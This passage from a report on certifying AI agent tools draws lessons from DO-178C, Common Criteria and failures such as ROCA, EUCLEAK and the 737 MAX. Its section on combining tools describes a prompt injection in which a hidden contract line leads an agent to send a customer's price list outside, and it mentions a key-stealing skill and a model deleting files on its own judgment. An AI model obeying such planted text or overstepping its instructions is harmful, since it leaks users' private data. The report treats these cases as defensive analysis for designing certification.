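The FAA delegates much of its approval work to people outside the agency. US law lets it delegate to individual engineers, known as designated engineering representatives, some of whom work for the manufacturer. The FAA can also authorize a company to run a unit of its own employees who approve designs on the agency's behalf.

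The manufacturer's engineers know the design better than any outsider could, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough specialists to replace them. But they depend on the manufacturer whose product they approve for their salaries and careers. In 2020, after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve new members of these units individually and made it illegal for supervisors at airliner manufacturers to interfere with the members' work.

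An issuer for agent tools would face the same shortage of expert reviewers, but it could not easily copy this solution. The FAA delegates to companies it already oversees and can penalize, whereas a ClawHub publisher may be a week-old anonymous account.

### What the method takes for granted

DO-178C works best when the requirements are right and change slowly, because almost all of its objectives involve checking something against a requirement. If a requirement is wrong, code that meets Level A will still implement it. When a manufacturer modifies approved software, it must first analyse what the change affects and what needs to be verified again. This is practical for aircraft makers because a flight-control function stays much the same for years. A skill's author can rewrite it in an afternoon, and the task it has to perform may change with each user request.

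DO-178C also assumes that the developer wants the software to work. It guards against honest mistakes by people at a known company, under a regulator that can ask for their records. A second engineer may catch a colleague's mistake, but the process offers little protection against a developer who sets out to deceive, because the developer writes the requirements, runs the tests and produces nearly all the evidence. Aviation covers deliberate attacks in separate guidance, DO-326A. Malice is one of the main reasons to want a label for agent tools, so an issuer could not treat it as secondary.

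Finally, a person has to be able to follow the reasoning from requirement to code. In ordinary design, an engineer can explain why each low-level requirement follows from the one above it, but machine learning breaks this chain of reasoning. The FAA explains that thousands of numerical weights take the place of the low-level requirements in a neural network, and no one can trace a particular weight to a particular purpose. Engineers can still check that a chip runs the network exactly as its developers defined it, but they cannot show in the same way that the definition does what the aircraft needs.

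Structural coverage does not help much either, because the program that runs a network is mostly repeated arithmetic. One input may exercise nearly every statement and reveal almost nothing about what the network has learned.

### How regulators approach learned components

The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once training ends, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It expects its existing aircraft rules to be adequate for learned systems but considers today's software guidance inadequate. It is working out what evidence is needed project by project, starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. Each new version needs its own safety assurance. Systems that keep learning in flight are still a research topic, because nobody can examine every version before it operates.

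EASA has been developing "learning assurance" to replace part of the missing evidence. Aviation Today (2021) reported that this approach is meant to shift scrutiny from the code to the training data and the learning process. Developers would have to show that the data are correct and represent the conditions in which the system will operate. The hardest part is guaranteeing that the system will also perform well on data it was not trained on.

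An industry standard along these lines is near publication but behind schedule. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering body, has worked on it since 2019. The draft, ARP6983 or ED-324, treats one or more models and the data processing they need as a single bounded item for assurance. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, due on 31 December 2026.

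Its first edition will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, and only up to Level C. A manufacturer cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for Level A or B. The draft also leaves out information security, which a separate group is now studying.

In Europe, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal was planned for 2026. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its latest technical guidance, which adds reinforcement learning (training by reward) and operations where no human is present. The comment period ended on 12 August.

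EASA also classifies AI systems by their role in decisions and how much a human can intervene, rather than by potential harm or depth of scrutiny. At Level 0, a system processes information with no link to a decision. At the intermediate levels, it may assist a person or make decisions itself under human oversight. At Level 3, it may act with little or no human involvement. Two systems that could do equal harm can therefore sit at different levels. EASA warns that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

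None of this yet provides an accepted way to assure the language model in an AI agent. EASA listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at a conference in September 2026. A model trained partly by reinforcement learning would fall outside the first edition of ARP6983. This gap matters particularly for skills, because a skill's written instructions have no effect until a language model interprets them.

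Run-time assurance partly addresses the problem by surrounding the learned component with a simpler system that monitors its behaviour and takes over if it leaves safe limits. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) examines this approach but still recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. In an agent host, the simple rule about signatures and approvals could play a similar role. Engineers could trace and test the rule by the methods of DO-178C, even though they cannot do so for the model it restricts. The rule would limit which actions the model could take but would not ensure that a permitted action was sensible.

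## How certified products have failed

The fifth premise behind graded assurance is that tools with higher grades fail less often or less badly. Evaluators have used Common Criteria since about 2000, and aircraft makers have used DO-178C and its earlier editions since the 1980s, so there should be enough history to test this. Both records include serious failures in products that had passed demanding checks, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the higher levels prevented any failures.

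### Matching certificates to known vulnerabilities

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, compared Common Criteria levels with the security flaws later found in certified products. They collected all 5,356 certificates on the official portal, 1,631 of them active and the rest archived. They searched for each product in the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly known flaws and the products they affect. The portal and the database name products differently, so a program matched them by vendor, version number and similarity of name. Two of the researchers checked the program's matches for 100 certificates and judged 89% of those matches correct.

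The program linked 362 certificates to 3,114 vulnerabilities. The most common kind was the buffer overflow, in which software writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Certified products had much the same kinds of flaw as open-source software. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The other 41% were already public, and the public documents often don't show whether the certified version included a fix.

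To compare vulnerabilities with assurance levels, the team counted only those that became public while the product's certificate was valid. It used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of −1 would mean that products with higher levels always had fewer or milder vulnerabilities, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship.

| What the grade measures | ρ with number of flaws | ρ with average severity |
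|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02* | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Version control: methods | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Version control: items covered | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Description of the product's interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03* | −0.33 |
| Statement of security objectives | −0.07 | −0.14* |
| Statement of security requirements | −0.07 | −0.12* |
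| Procedures for fixing flaws (ALC_FLR) | 0.06* | 0.14* |

*\* No statistically significant negative link at the 1% level.*

Seven of the nine individual requirements correlated with fewer known flaws, but only very weakly. Squaring ρ gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in one ranking the other accounts for, and even −0.08 comes to less than 1%. The overall level had no significant correlation with the number of flaws, but higher levels did correlate with lower average severity (ρ = −0.28, or about 8% of the variation).

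In the last row of the table, products whose developers had committed to procedures for fixing flaws had slightly more known flaws than others. The researchers tested only for negative links, but their figures imply that a test for a positive link would have been significant. Such procedures seem unlikely to make products worse. A developer who invites reports and publishes fixes will have more entries in the database.

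### Why the correlation may mislead

The number of flaws recorded in a product depends partly on how hard people look for them. A widely used operating system attracts thousands of researchers and criminals, whereas an obscure network gateway may have no recorded flaws because nobody has tried to break it. If popular products cluster at particular assurance levels, the correlation between level and recorded flaws partly reflects how much scrutiny the products received.

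Severity scores are also hard to compare across assurance levels. The standard scoring system, CVSS, gives higher scores to flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network than to similar flaws that require physical access. If products at higher levels tend to be less exposed to the internet, their flaws will score lower even if their code is no better. Average severity can also be calculated only for products with at least one recorded flaw, which are a small and unusual group.

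Vendors also choose their own assurance level. A company that can afford a deep evaluation may have better engineers to begin with. The deepest evaluations are practical only for simple products, which probably have fewer flaws whether or not a laboratory examines them.

Janovsky and colleagues found that the share of products with known flaws was about the same in every category except smart cards, which offers some reassurance. But they did not compare similar products at different levels. They also had to leave smart cards out of the correlations, because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. The database contained only two distinct flaws for certified cards, affecting 23 certificates. Many of the products certified at the highest levels are smart cards and their chips, so the study could not test the levels where evaluators work hardest.

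Some of the errors could hide a real benefit of deeper evaluation. The program matched whole products, so it counted a flaw against the certificate even if the evaluators had never examined the part containing it. The results are therefore weak evidence either way about whether deeper evaluation helps.

### Nine ways an evaluation can go wrong

Statistics like these cannot explain how a flaw gets past an evaluation. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) sorts evaluation failures into nine classes, based on public documents and Patel's work at an American laboratory between 2019 and 2021.

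| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1: scope | The vendor draws the wrong boundary around what evaluators will examine. | The vendor leaves user login to a separate company directory, so evaluators assume that it works. |
| E2: profile conformance | The product cannot do what its protection profile requires. | The profile requires local storage for audit records, and the device has none. |
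| E3: requirement coverage | The product behaves differently from its security target. | The vendor claims twelve encryption options, and the device offers nine. |
| E4: evidence | Documents or test records do not support the verdict. | Nobody can connect the stated version number to the firmware in the laboratory. |
| E5: cryptography | The vendor makes exact claims about components that other companies built. | The certificate for an encryption library does not cover the key size in use. |
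| E6: test coverage | Evaluators test the easy parts more thoroughly than the hard ones. | A device gets more testing when it receives connections than when it starts them. |
| E7: vulnerability analysis | A limited search misses a flaw. | Attackers defeated a certified PIN terminal with a small hole and a paperclip. |
| E8: guidance | Users cannot reach or keep the certified configuration. | A security setting disappears when the device restarts. |
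| E9: drift | The product or its settings change after certification. | A security patch turns the product into a version that nobody has certified. |

Patel attributes seven of the classes to decisions vendors could have made differently. E7 and E9 are harder to prevent because they come from the method itself. Evaluators have limited time to search for flaws nobody has thought of yet, and they certify one fixed version of a product that will soon change. Patel does not estimate how common any class is.

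Some failures fit several classes. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates that vendors had issued after flaws in their certified products became public. One vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public beforehand, which suggests both a poor search (E7) and slow maintenance (E9). Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and revised the guidance so that users would keep it switched off, which works only if they read the guidance (E8).

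### Four flaws in certified chips

The best-known failures of Common Criteria involve chips that store secret keys. Patel puts ROCA in class E7. The classes for the other three failures in this table follow from Patel's definitions.

| Flaw | Certified level | Time from certification to disclosure | What the evaluation did | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | EAL5+ and EAL6+ | About 5 years (2012 to 2017) | Missed it | E7 |
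| TPM-Fail | EAL4+ | About 1 year (2018 to 2019) | Apparently missed it | E7 |
| Minerva | EAL4+ for the card | 7 years for the card, 10 for the chip's library | The chip's claims excluded it, and the card's evaluation missed it | E5 |
| EUCLEAK | Up to EAL6+, with AVA_VAN.4 or 5 | 14 years (2010 to 2024) | Missed it about 80 times | E7 |

**ROCA.** An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers. Their product is public, but finding the primes from it should be impossible in practice. A software library on chips made by the German manufacturer Infineon chose primes with a recognizable structure, which left an attacker far fewer possibilities to search. An attacker needed only the public half of the key, according to *ROCA* (2017), a page by CRoCS, the research centre that helped find the flaw. Renting enough computing power would have cost at most $76 for a 1,024-bit key and about $40,000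 for a 2,048-bit key. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Nemec (2017) estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

The library was part of the certified product. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI (2012), listed the vulnerable version, 1.02.013, in the title of its certificate for one Infineon chip, which was certified at EAL6+ according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*. BSI (2015) certified the chip again with the same version of the library. The titles do not show how closely evaluators examined the library's key generation. The researchers discovered the flaw by looking for statistical patterns in large numbers of keys collected from smart cards. They did not need the source code, so a laboratory could have run the same analysis.

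Estonia's national identity cards contained a certified chip with the faulty library behind ROCA, but the government found out only in early September 2017, shortly before local elections in which citizens could use the cards to vote online. Janovsky and colleagues explain that EU governments had received a warning in June, but it named two other products and did not name Infineon. Shared components are common among certified products. According to sec-certs' *Research*, at least 10% of the Common Criteria ecosystem relies on a dozen of them.

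**The three timing flaws.** TPM-Fail, Minerva and EUCLEAK all involve ECDSA, a widely used method for digital signatures. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number *k*, called a nonce, and combines it with its permanent private key *d*. The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*. If *h* is a number computed from the message and *N* is a public constant, then:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

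Everything on the right except the nonce *k* is public, so anyone who learns a single nonce can calculate the private key. A few bits of each nonce can be enough if an attacker collects them from many signatures. In all three cases, the time the chip took for some step depended on the nonce, so careful measurements revealed part of the nonce.

The **TPM-Fail** flaw affected an STMicroelectronics chip that stores keys inside a computer. Signing is one of the chip's basic functions, so the evaluation most likely covered the faulty operation and missed the leak. The discoverers linked the flaw to one certificate, but Janovsky and colleagues followed the references between certificates and found six that covered vulnerable versions of the chip.

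The **Minerva** vulnerability affected the Athena IDProtect smart card. The card used a certified library from Atmel that offered two sets of functions, one secure and one fast. The library's security target disclosed that the fast set had no protection against attackers who measure the chip's power consumption. The card's developer apparently used the fast functions by mistake. The library's certificate was accurate, but the card's evaluators did not notice that the card relied on the unprotected functions. An agent tool could fail in the same way if its author called a well-tested component in an untested mode.

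In the EUCLEAK attack, Roche (2024) extracted the private key from a YubiKey, a small device that people use to log in to websites. To make a signature, its certified Infineon chip had to invert a nonce, a secret number used only once, and the time this took varied. Infineon had tried to hide the nonce by first multiplying it by a random 32-bit number, but such a number has only about four billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all.

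Infineon's chips and the faulty part of the library went through about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, all at the two highest grades of attack testing. Evaluators at those grades have the full source code. Roche found the flaw without it, by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. In fairness to the evaluators, this took two years, with long breaks, and Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the algorithm.

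Evaluators may accept a known weakness if exploiting it takes a stronger attacker than the vendor claims to resist, but this exception does not seem to cover EUCLEAK. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some BSI-certified products needed updated software to meet their security criteria, and that BSI issued three new certificates for patched chips. In its entry for one of these chips, BSI (2024) describes the changes only as "optimizations and bugfixes". The patched chip has the same grade of attack testing, AVA_VAN.4, as the vulnerable ones, so a buyer comparing grades could not tell it from the chips that leaked their keys.

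The patch came too late for many devices. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025), a follow-up talk, listed new library versions for every affected chip family except the oldest, which includes the YubiKey's chip. Yubico had already switched new devices to its own library, but owners cannot update the software on older ones.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and a wrong classification

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. A software function called MCAS responded by pushing the nose down, and pushed it down again after the pilots raised it. Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s.

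The software did what Boeing had specified, but Boeing's engineers had earlier misjudged how dangerous an unintended activation would be. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated this hazard "major" in normal flight, which corresponds to Level C. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. It tested this assumption in a simulator by making the nose drop, but did not simulate a faulty sensor. A real sensor failure also set off several other warnings, which made it harder for the crew to work out what was wrong.

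Boeing had evidence against its assumption. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

The rating affected the design as well as the amount of checking. Aviation rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their 2019 final report that, under Boeing's assumptions, relying on one sensor met all the certification requirements.

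The original version of MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended the function to low speeds and allowed movements of up to 2.5 degrees, but did not change the hazard rating. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in 2019 that Boeing had never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in its certification documents. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's staff.

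Developing the MCAS code to Level A would not have solved the problem by itself. More thorough tests would have further confirmed that the program pushed the nose down in response to a single sensor. The corrected version, which the FAA approved in November 2020, changed the requirements so that MCAS compares two sensors and activates only once per event.

The MAX also had a defect of the opposite kind, in which the code failed to implement a correct requirement. DO-178C is supposed to catch this kind of mistake. Boeing's requirements included a standard warning whenever the two sensors disagreed, but the display software showed it only on aircraft with a separate optional indicator, so it did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in 2017, concluded that it did not affect safety, and planned to fix it in a later update. In 2019, Boeing acknowledged that the software had not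 met the requirements.

### The 787's counter and the A320's recall

Each of the Boeing 787's electrical generators has a control unit, and all the units run the same software. In a 2015 safety directive, the FAA warned that a counter in this software would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. If an airline had switched on the four main units at the same time, all four would shut down together and the aircraft would lose its alternating-current power, even in flight. The FAA considered that this could lead to a loss of control. Boeing had found the problem in laboratory testing, before it affected any flight.

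The FAA did not describe the counter in detail, but the timing suggests a common programming mistake. A signed 32-bit counter can count up to 2³¹ − 1, so if it advances a hundred times a second, it overflows after about 248.6 days. The FAA told airlines to switch the power off and on again at least every 120 days until Boeing had new software.

Regulators approved the Boeing 787 a few months before DO-178C appeared, so its developers worked to the previous edition, DO-178B, which had the same five levels. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise, and it could easily have missed the counter overflow in the generator control units. The line that advances the counter runs in the first second of any test, so it counts as covered long before the counter overflows. Having four generators also gave less protection than it seemed to, because all four control units contained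 the same mistake.

This may have been a coding error or a gap in the requirements. Nobody would have wanted the generators to stop after eight months, so the code certainly did not do what was intended. But if no written requirement covered months of continuous operation, the code could still have met every requirement.

The Airbus A320 recall is even harder to classify. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Mexico to New Jersey pitched down without a command from the pilots, and several people on board went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a computer that controls the aircraft's elevators and ailerons. On 28 November, EASA issued an emergency directive, identifying the computer as a possible contributor to the incident and warning that, in the worst case, an elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. A failure that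 severe would call for Level A.

About 6,000 aircraft needed the fix. Airlines reinstalled an earlier version of the software on most of them, while some older aircraft needed new hardware. Since the earlier version was enough for most of the fleet, an update had probably weakened a system that had worked for years by making the computer less tolerant of corrupted data. EASA's directive did not settle whether the new requirements had left out a protection or the code had failed to implement it.

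DO-178C does little to catch wrong requirements, which contributed to the MAX crashes and may have contributed to the 787 and A320 cases. An issuer that assigned consequence classes to agent tools would run the same risk as Boeing if it did not review a tool's class when an update gave the tool more access.

### What the record of failures leaves out

These cases are a biased sample, because investigators write reports about crashes and researchers publish successful attacks. They rarely write about the crash that a second engineer prevented by catching a sign error, or the weak chip that a vendor fixed after a laboratory broke it. Patel notes that the laboratory's detailed technical report stays confidential even when the product passes. Flaws that evaluators catch before certification therefore seldom appear in public counts.

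Flying has also become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that the risk of death on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Software took over many more of an aircraft's functions in that time, so the improvement would be surprising if the industry's methods for developing software were useless. But engines, pilot training, collision warnings and accident investigation also improved, and the death rate cannot show how much each contributed.

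Certified chips also resist most of the people who might attack them. To use EUCLEAK, an attacker must obtain the device, open it, and measure it with about €10,000 of equipment and considerable skill. Most account theft involves tricking people remotely, and a YubiKey still protects against that. Roche therefore advises owners to keep using the affected devices rather than give up hardware keys. This argument does not apply to ROCA, because that attack needed no access to the device.

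### Whether higher levels prevent failures

Neither industry has run a fair test, which would compare similar products that received different amounts of scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their quality. Common Criteria vendors choose their own levels, so differences in the kinds of product at each level could explain the link between level and severity.

In aviation, the potential harm from a failure sets the software's level, so Level A failures will tend to be worse than Level D failures even if Level A development works extremely well.

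In *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003), Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ described an inspection of software from the C-130J military transport aircraft. The developers had already finished their own checks under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. The analysts found no clear difference in defect rates between Level A and Level B programs, which suggests that the extra work at Level A, mainly stricter test coverage and more independent checking, may do little to reduce defects. However, the programs did different jobs, most defects in code never cause a failure, and the comparison did not include Levels C and D, where the required work falls much more steeply.

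The fifth premise therefore remains unproven for both Common Criteria and DO-178C. Careful checking plausibly prevents failures, and the cases in which checkers missed something do not refute this. But neither standard's record shows how much safety an extra level adds, so an issuer for agent tools could not assume that adopting the levels would make the tools safer.

Marketplaces could produce better evidence than either industry has. ClawHub alone lists tens of thousands of tools, many of which do similar things with similar access. An issuer could choose at random which tools get a deeper examination, keep monitoring all of them, and compare how many in each group later turn out to be harmful. It would have to search both groups equally hard for problems. Otherwise, the counts would reflect how closely each group was searched rather than how safe its tools were, which is the main weakness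 of the Common Criteria data.

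## What a certificate would cover, and for how long

A certificate is useful only if the user runs the same tool that the evaluator examined. The first premise behind graded assurance is that an issuer can define a tool's boundary and hold everything inside it fixed. This is easy for some agent tools but impossible for others unless the developer changes how they work.

The standard way to identify a file exactly is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing one comma gives a completely different code, and nobody knows how to construct two different files that share a code under modern methods. To cover a folder, the evaluator hashes each file, lists the file names next to their hashes, and hashes the list. A host can then detect any change by repeating the calculation before it loads the folder. A match doesn't prove that the files are safe, only that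 they are the same, so Rankaj, the weather skill that stole keys, could also have passed this check.

### Where the boundary falls

| Tool | What a hash can fix | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only skill | Every instruction file in the folder | The model that reads the instructions, the host, and the other tools loaded |
| Skill with scripts | The instructions, the scripts, and the exact software libraries if the author lists them | Any library the author did not fix, the user's operating system, the online services the scripts contact, and everything that can change around a text-only skill |
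| Connector on the developer's server | The list of functions it offers, with their descriptions and inputs | The code on the server, the data behind it, what the developer does with users' data, and the functions themselves |
| Skill that relies on an outside web page | The folder, including the page's address, and a copy of the page from the day of the review | The live page and who controls it |

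For a text-only skill, such as a style guide, the evaluator can hash everything the publisher supplies. Most skills contain no scripts. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found scripts in 44.1% of skills on ClawHub, but in 11.8% to 15.7% of those on GitHub and the marketplaces skills.sh and SkillsDirectory. However, a text-only skill can still include instructions for an agent to download and run a program, much like the instructions the ClawHavoc skills gave their users. The evaluator would then have to bring that program inside the boundary too, or refuse the certificate.

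Scripts can depend on software that is not in the folder, as Red Hat's *Agent skills* (2026) points out. If a script asks for the latest version of a library, two people who install the same certified folder a month apart may run different code. The author can prevent this with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every library, including the ones that other libraries need.

A connector that runs on the developer's server is harder to certify, because the user receives only a description of its functions. The host can hash that description and stop using the connector if it changes. This would catch a mail connector that added a function for deleting messages, but not one that started keeping copies of the messages it searched. Anthropic warns that developers can change the functions of third-party connectors at any time, even after Anthropic has reviewed them.

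The European Commission says that under EUCC, the European version of Common Criteria, a vendor must ensure that the products it sells as certified are "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory examined. A connector's developer could make the same commitment, but outsiders could not verify it. The server could even recognize the evaluator's requests and answer them differently from other users' requests.

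Skills often have ordinary reasons to rely on outside pages. An automated audit on skills.sh flagged a skill that tells the agent to fetch the current documentation for an Anthropic software kit from GitHub. The site has a similar warning about a skill that downloads a small file to check whether it needs an update (skills.sh, 2026). In both cases, whoever controls the outside file can influence what the agent does next. The first skill's author could put a copy of the documentation in the skill's folder, or link to a fixed version on GitHub instead of the latest. Either change would bring the page inside the boundary, but the agent's documentation would then go out of date.

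### Instructions that a model has to interpret

An unchanged folder can produce different behaviour when a different model reads it. Suppose a skill tells the agent to "remove outdated files before publishing". One model might list the files and ask the user, while a newer one might decide which files are outdated and delete them. Both have followed the text, and the folder's hash is the same. The same model may also respond differently from one run to the next.

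The same certified file can be riskier in one host program than in another. In at least one major host, for example, the "allowed-tools" field switches off confirmation prompts. Other installed skills can also interfere, because the model may pick a new skill with a similar description instead of the certified one.

Replacing the model is the change most likely to alter how a skill behaves, but an issuer that followed Common Criteria could end up treating it as minor. The issuer could count the model and host as part of the skill's surroundings and assume that they behave as expected, as Common Criteria does with the factory that loads keys onto a chip. Under CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the Common Criteria rules for changed products, new hardware or software outside the boundary usually counts as a minor change if the interface stays the same. A new model has the same interface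 as the old one, since both take in text and produce text and requests to use tools.

The certificate could instead name the model, host and settings that the evaluator used, which would make it accurate but narrow. Three models in four hosts already make 12 configurations, and the leading developers release new models several times a year.

Some claims, such as that a folder contains no scripts and mentions no outside address, remain true whichever model reads the folder, so the certificate doesn't need to list models for them. A claim that the agent will always ask before deleting a file depends on the model, so the certificate has to name the model the evaluator tested it with.

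### How two harmless tools can leak a file

Suppose one tool reads documents in the user's folders but has no network access, while another sends messages but cannot open files. If both pass every check, an evaluator can truthfully certify that the first sends nothing out and the second reads nothing private.

A user who has installed both asks the agent to summarize a contract from a supplier.

1. The agent opens the contract with the reading tool.
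2. Someone at the supplier has hidden a line in the contract, telling AI agents to send the customer's price list to an outside address for "verification".
3. The model mistakes this line for part of the user's request and opens the price list.
4. The agent passes the contents to the messaging tool, which sends them.

Both tools did what their certificates describe. The leak required access to private files and a way to send data out, and the agent had both only because the user had installed the two tools together. A leak could also happen without an attacker, if the agent attached the wrong file to a legitimate message.

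There are too many combinations of tools for evaluators to test them all. The 64,000 listings on ClawHub make about two billion pairs, and 20 installed tools make over a million possible subsets. It would be more practical for each certificate to list the abilities a tool adds, such as reading private files or sending data out, and for the host to track the combined set. If the issuer recognized five such abilities, there would be at most 32 combinations to consider, however many tools existed. Once the agent had opened a private file, the host could ask for the user's approval before sending any message. The host would enforce that rule, so an evaluator would have to examine the host as well.

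Skills fit this approach less well than connectors do. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that nothing isolates a skill's logic from the agent's authority. A skill can therefore direct the agent to use any file, command or account the agent can reach, and an accurate list of the skill's abilities might have to include everything the host allows. Written instructions have no equivalent of the partitioning that separates programs on an aircraft computer.

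### How Common Criteria handles change

Common Criteria has a procedure for extending a certificate to a changed product, called assurance continuity. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) bases Sweden's procedure on a 2024 edition of the rules, but the 2021 edition describes the basic steps in detail:

- The developer starts from the certified version, describes every change, and works out which evidence each change affects, such as the design, the tests or the user guidance.
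- The developer sends this impact analysis to the authority that oversaw the original evaluation, which decides whether the changes are minor or major.
- If they are minor, the certificate also applies to the new version, and the authority publishes a short report on the changes. If they are major, a laboratory re-evaluates the product but reuses any earlier results that still apply.

DO-178C has a similar rule for changes to aircraft software.

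The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. CCDB notes that a change to much of a product may leave the assurance intact, while a change to a very small part may have far-reaching effects. The effect of a bug fix is unpredictable, and several minor changes can add up to a major one. The EU adopted the same distinction in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which defines a major change as one that "may adversely impact" the assurance a certificate expresses.

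This procedure would not transfer easily to agent tools, partly because the less the original evaluation covered, the more changes count as minor. At EAL1, the developer supplies no source code as evidence, so rewriting the code would not affect the evidence. If a tier were based on a quick look at a tool's description, the publisher could replace everything else and keep the tier just as easily.

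The procedure also relies on the developer's honesty, because the developer writes the impact analysis. CCDB explicitly assumes that the authority has an appropriate level of trust in the developer. That may be reasonable for a chip manufacturer that has worked with the same authority for years, but not for a developer whose ClawHub account is a week old.

A certificate carried over to a new version does not cover attack methods discovered since the original evaluation. Covering them requires a re-assessment, in which the laboratory repeats its vulnerability analysis even if the product is unchanged.

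### Certificates that depend on other certificates

A bank card may combine a chip, a cryptographic library, an operating system and a payment program, all from different companies. Composite evaluation lets a laboratory build on earlier evaluations instead of examining every layer again. ENISA's *Composite product evaluation* says one aim is to evaluate a platform once for several applications and customers.

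The laboratory that examined the chip writes a special report for evaluators of products built on it. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024) requires the chip to have a valid certificate, normally at the same level as the finished product or higher. Other evaluators may reuse the chip report for at most 18 months, and in a chain of products, this limit applies to the oldest report. If the chip's report dates from January 2025 and the operating system's from October 2025, an evaluation of the payment program submitted in September 2026 would be too late, because the chip's report would be 20 months old. The certifier can demand a re-assessment sooner if attack methods change significantly.

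Agents have similar layers, with the model at the bottom, the host above it and the tools on top. An issuer could evaluate a model and host together, and many tool certificates could build on the result. But a card maker knows exactly which chip is in the card, whereas a skill's author usually doesn't know which model will read it. Building on an evaluated host also would not by itself prevent leaks between tools that run side by side.

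Reusing components also lets one flaw affect many certificates. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, examined 2,712 references among 5,394 Common Criteria certificates. They classified 400 by hand, then used these to train and test a program that separated the remaining references to shared components from those to earlier versions of the same product. About 62% of smart-card products shared a component with another certified product, compared with under 3% of products unrelated to smart cards. By November 2023, ten chips affected 23% of all smart cards with valid certificates. An Infineon chip with the faulty library behind the ROCA vulnerability had the most products depending on it, directly or indirectly, with 77.

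A flaw in a chip doesn't always affect the products built on it, because they may never use the faulty function. To estimate how far a flaw might spread, the team looked more closely at groups of connected certificates. In 170 of the 245 references they checked, the product contained the whole component, the kind of link most likely to pass on a serious flaw. They left out the largest group, with 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand.

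National schemes also differed in how strictly they applied the 18-month limit. Only 1% of Dutch smart-card evaluations relied on a certificate older than that, compared with 19% of French and 23% of German ones. Some of those components may have had an unpublished re-assessment, and the French share was only 4% for certificates issued since 2020. In a more extreme case, eight certificates for versions of the KoCoBox MED+, a network device, relied on a smart card whose certificate had already been archived. The latest of these versions were certified almost three years after the card's certificate was archived.

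Janovsky and colleagues had to extract these relationships from documents written for human readers. An issuer for agent tools could avoid much of this work by requiring every certificate to list its components by hash. Hosts could then find every affected tool within minutes of a flaw becoming public and enforce age limits automatically.

### Five-year certificates and weekly updates

An EUCC certificate normally lasts up to five years. Eurosmart (2022), an association of digital-security companies, considers this short for identity documents, which are usually valid for ten years, because suppliers must renew the certificate several times over a product's life.

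Skills change much faster. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 47.4% of the repositories in one sample had been updated within the previous week. The sample contained repositories with skills that scanners had flagged, but a random set of repositories had similar characteristics. The figure probably overstates how often skills change, because an update to a repository may leave the skill itself untouched.

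*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills. Revised skills changed often, and in most of them the latest version differed from the first in a rule or procedure, not just in spelling or layout. More than a third of the recorded edits carried the signature of an AI agent or another automated program. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that many changes make skills more refined and complete, but that verification and security remain underdeveloped.

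A skill updated weekly would go through about 78 versions in 18 months and 260 in five years. If each review took a month, the author would publish about four more versions before the certificate arrived.

EUCC has a faster route for urgent fixes. A vendor can have its patching procedure assessed during the original certification. If someone later confirms a critical vulnerability, the vendor may release a patch immediately, as long as it submits the patch to the laboratory within five working days. On an open marketplace, an attacker could abuse this route by describing malware as an urgent fix.

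### Tools that changed after review or listing

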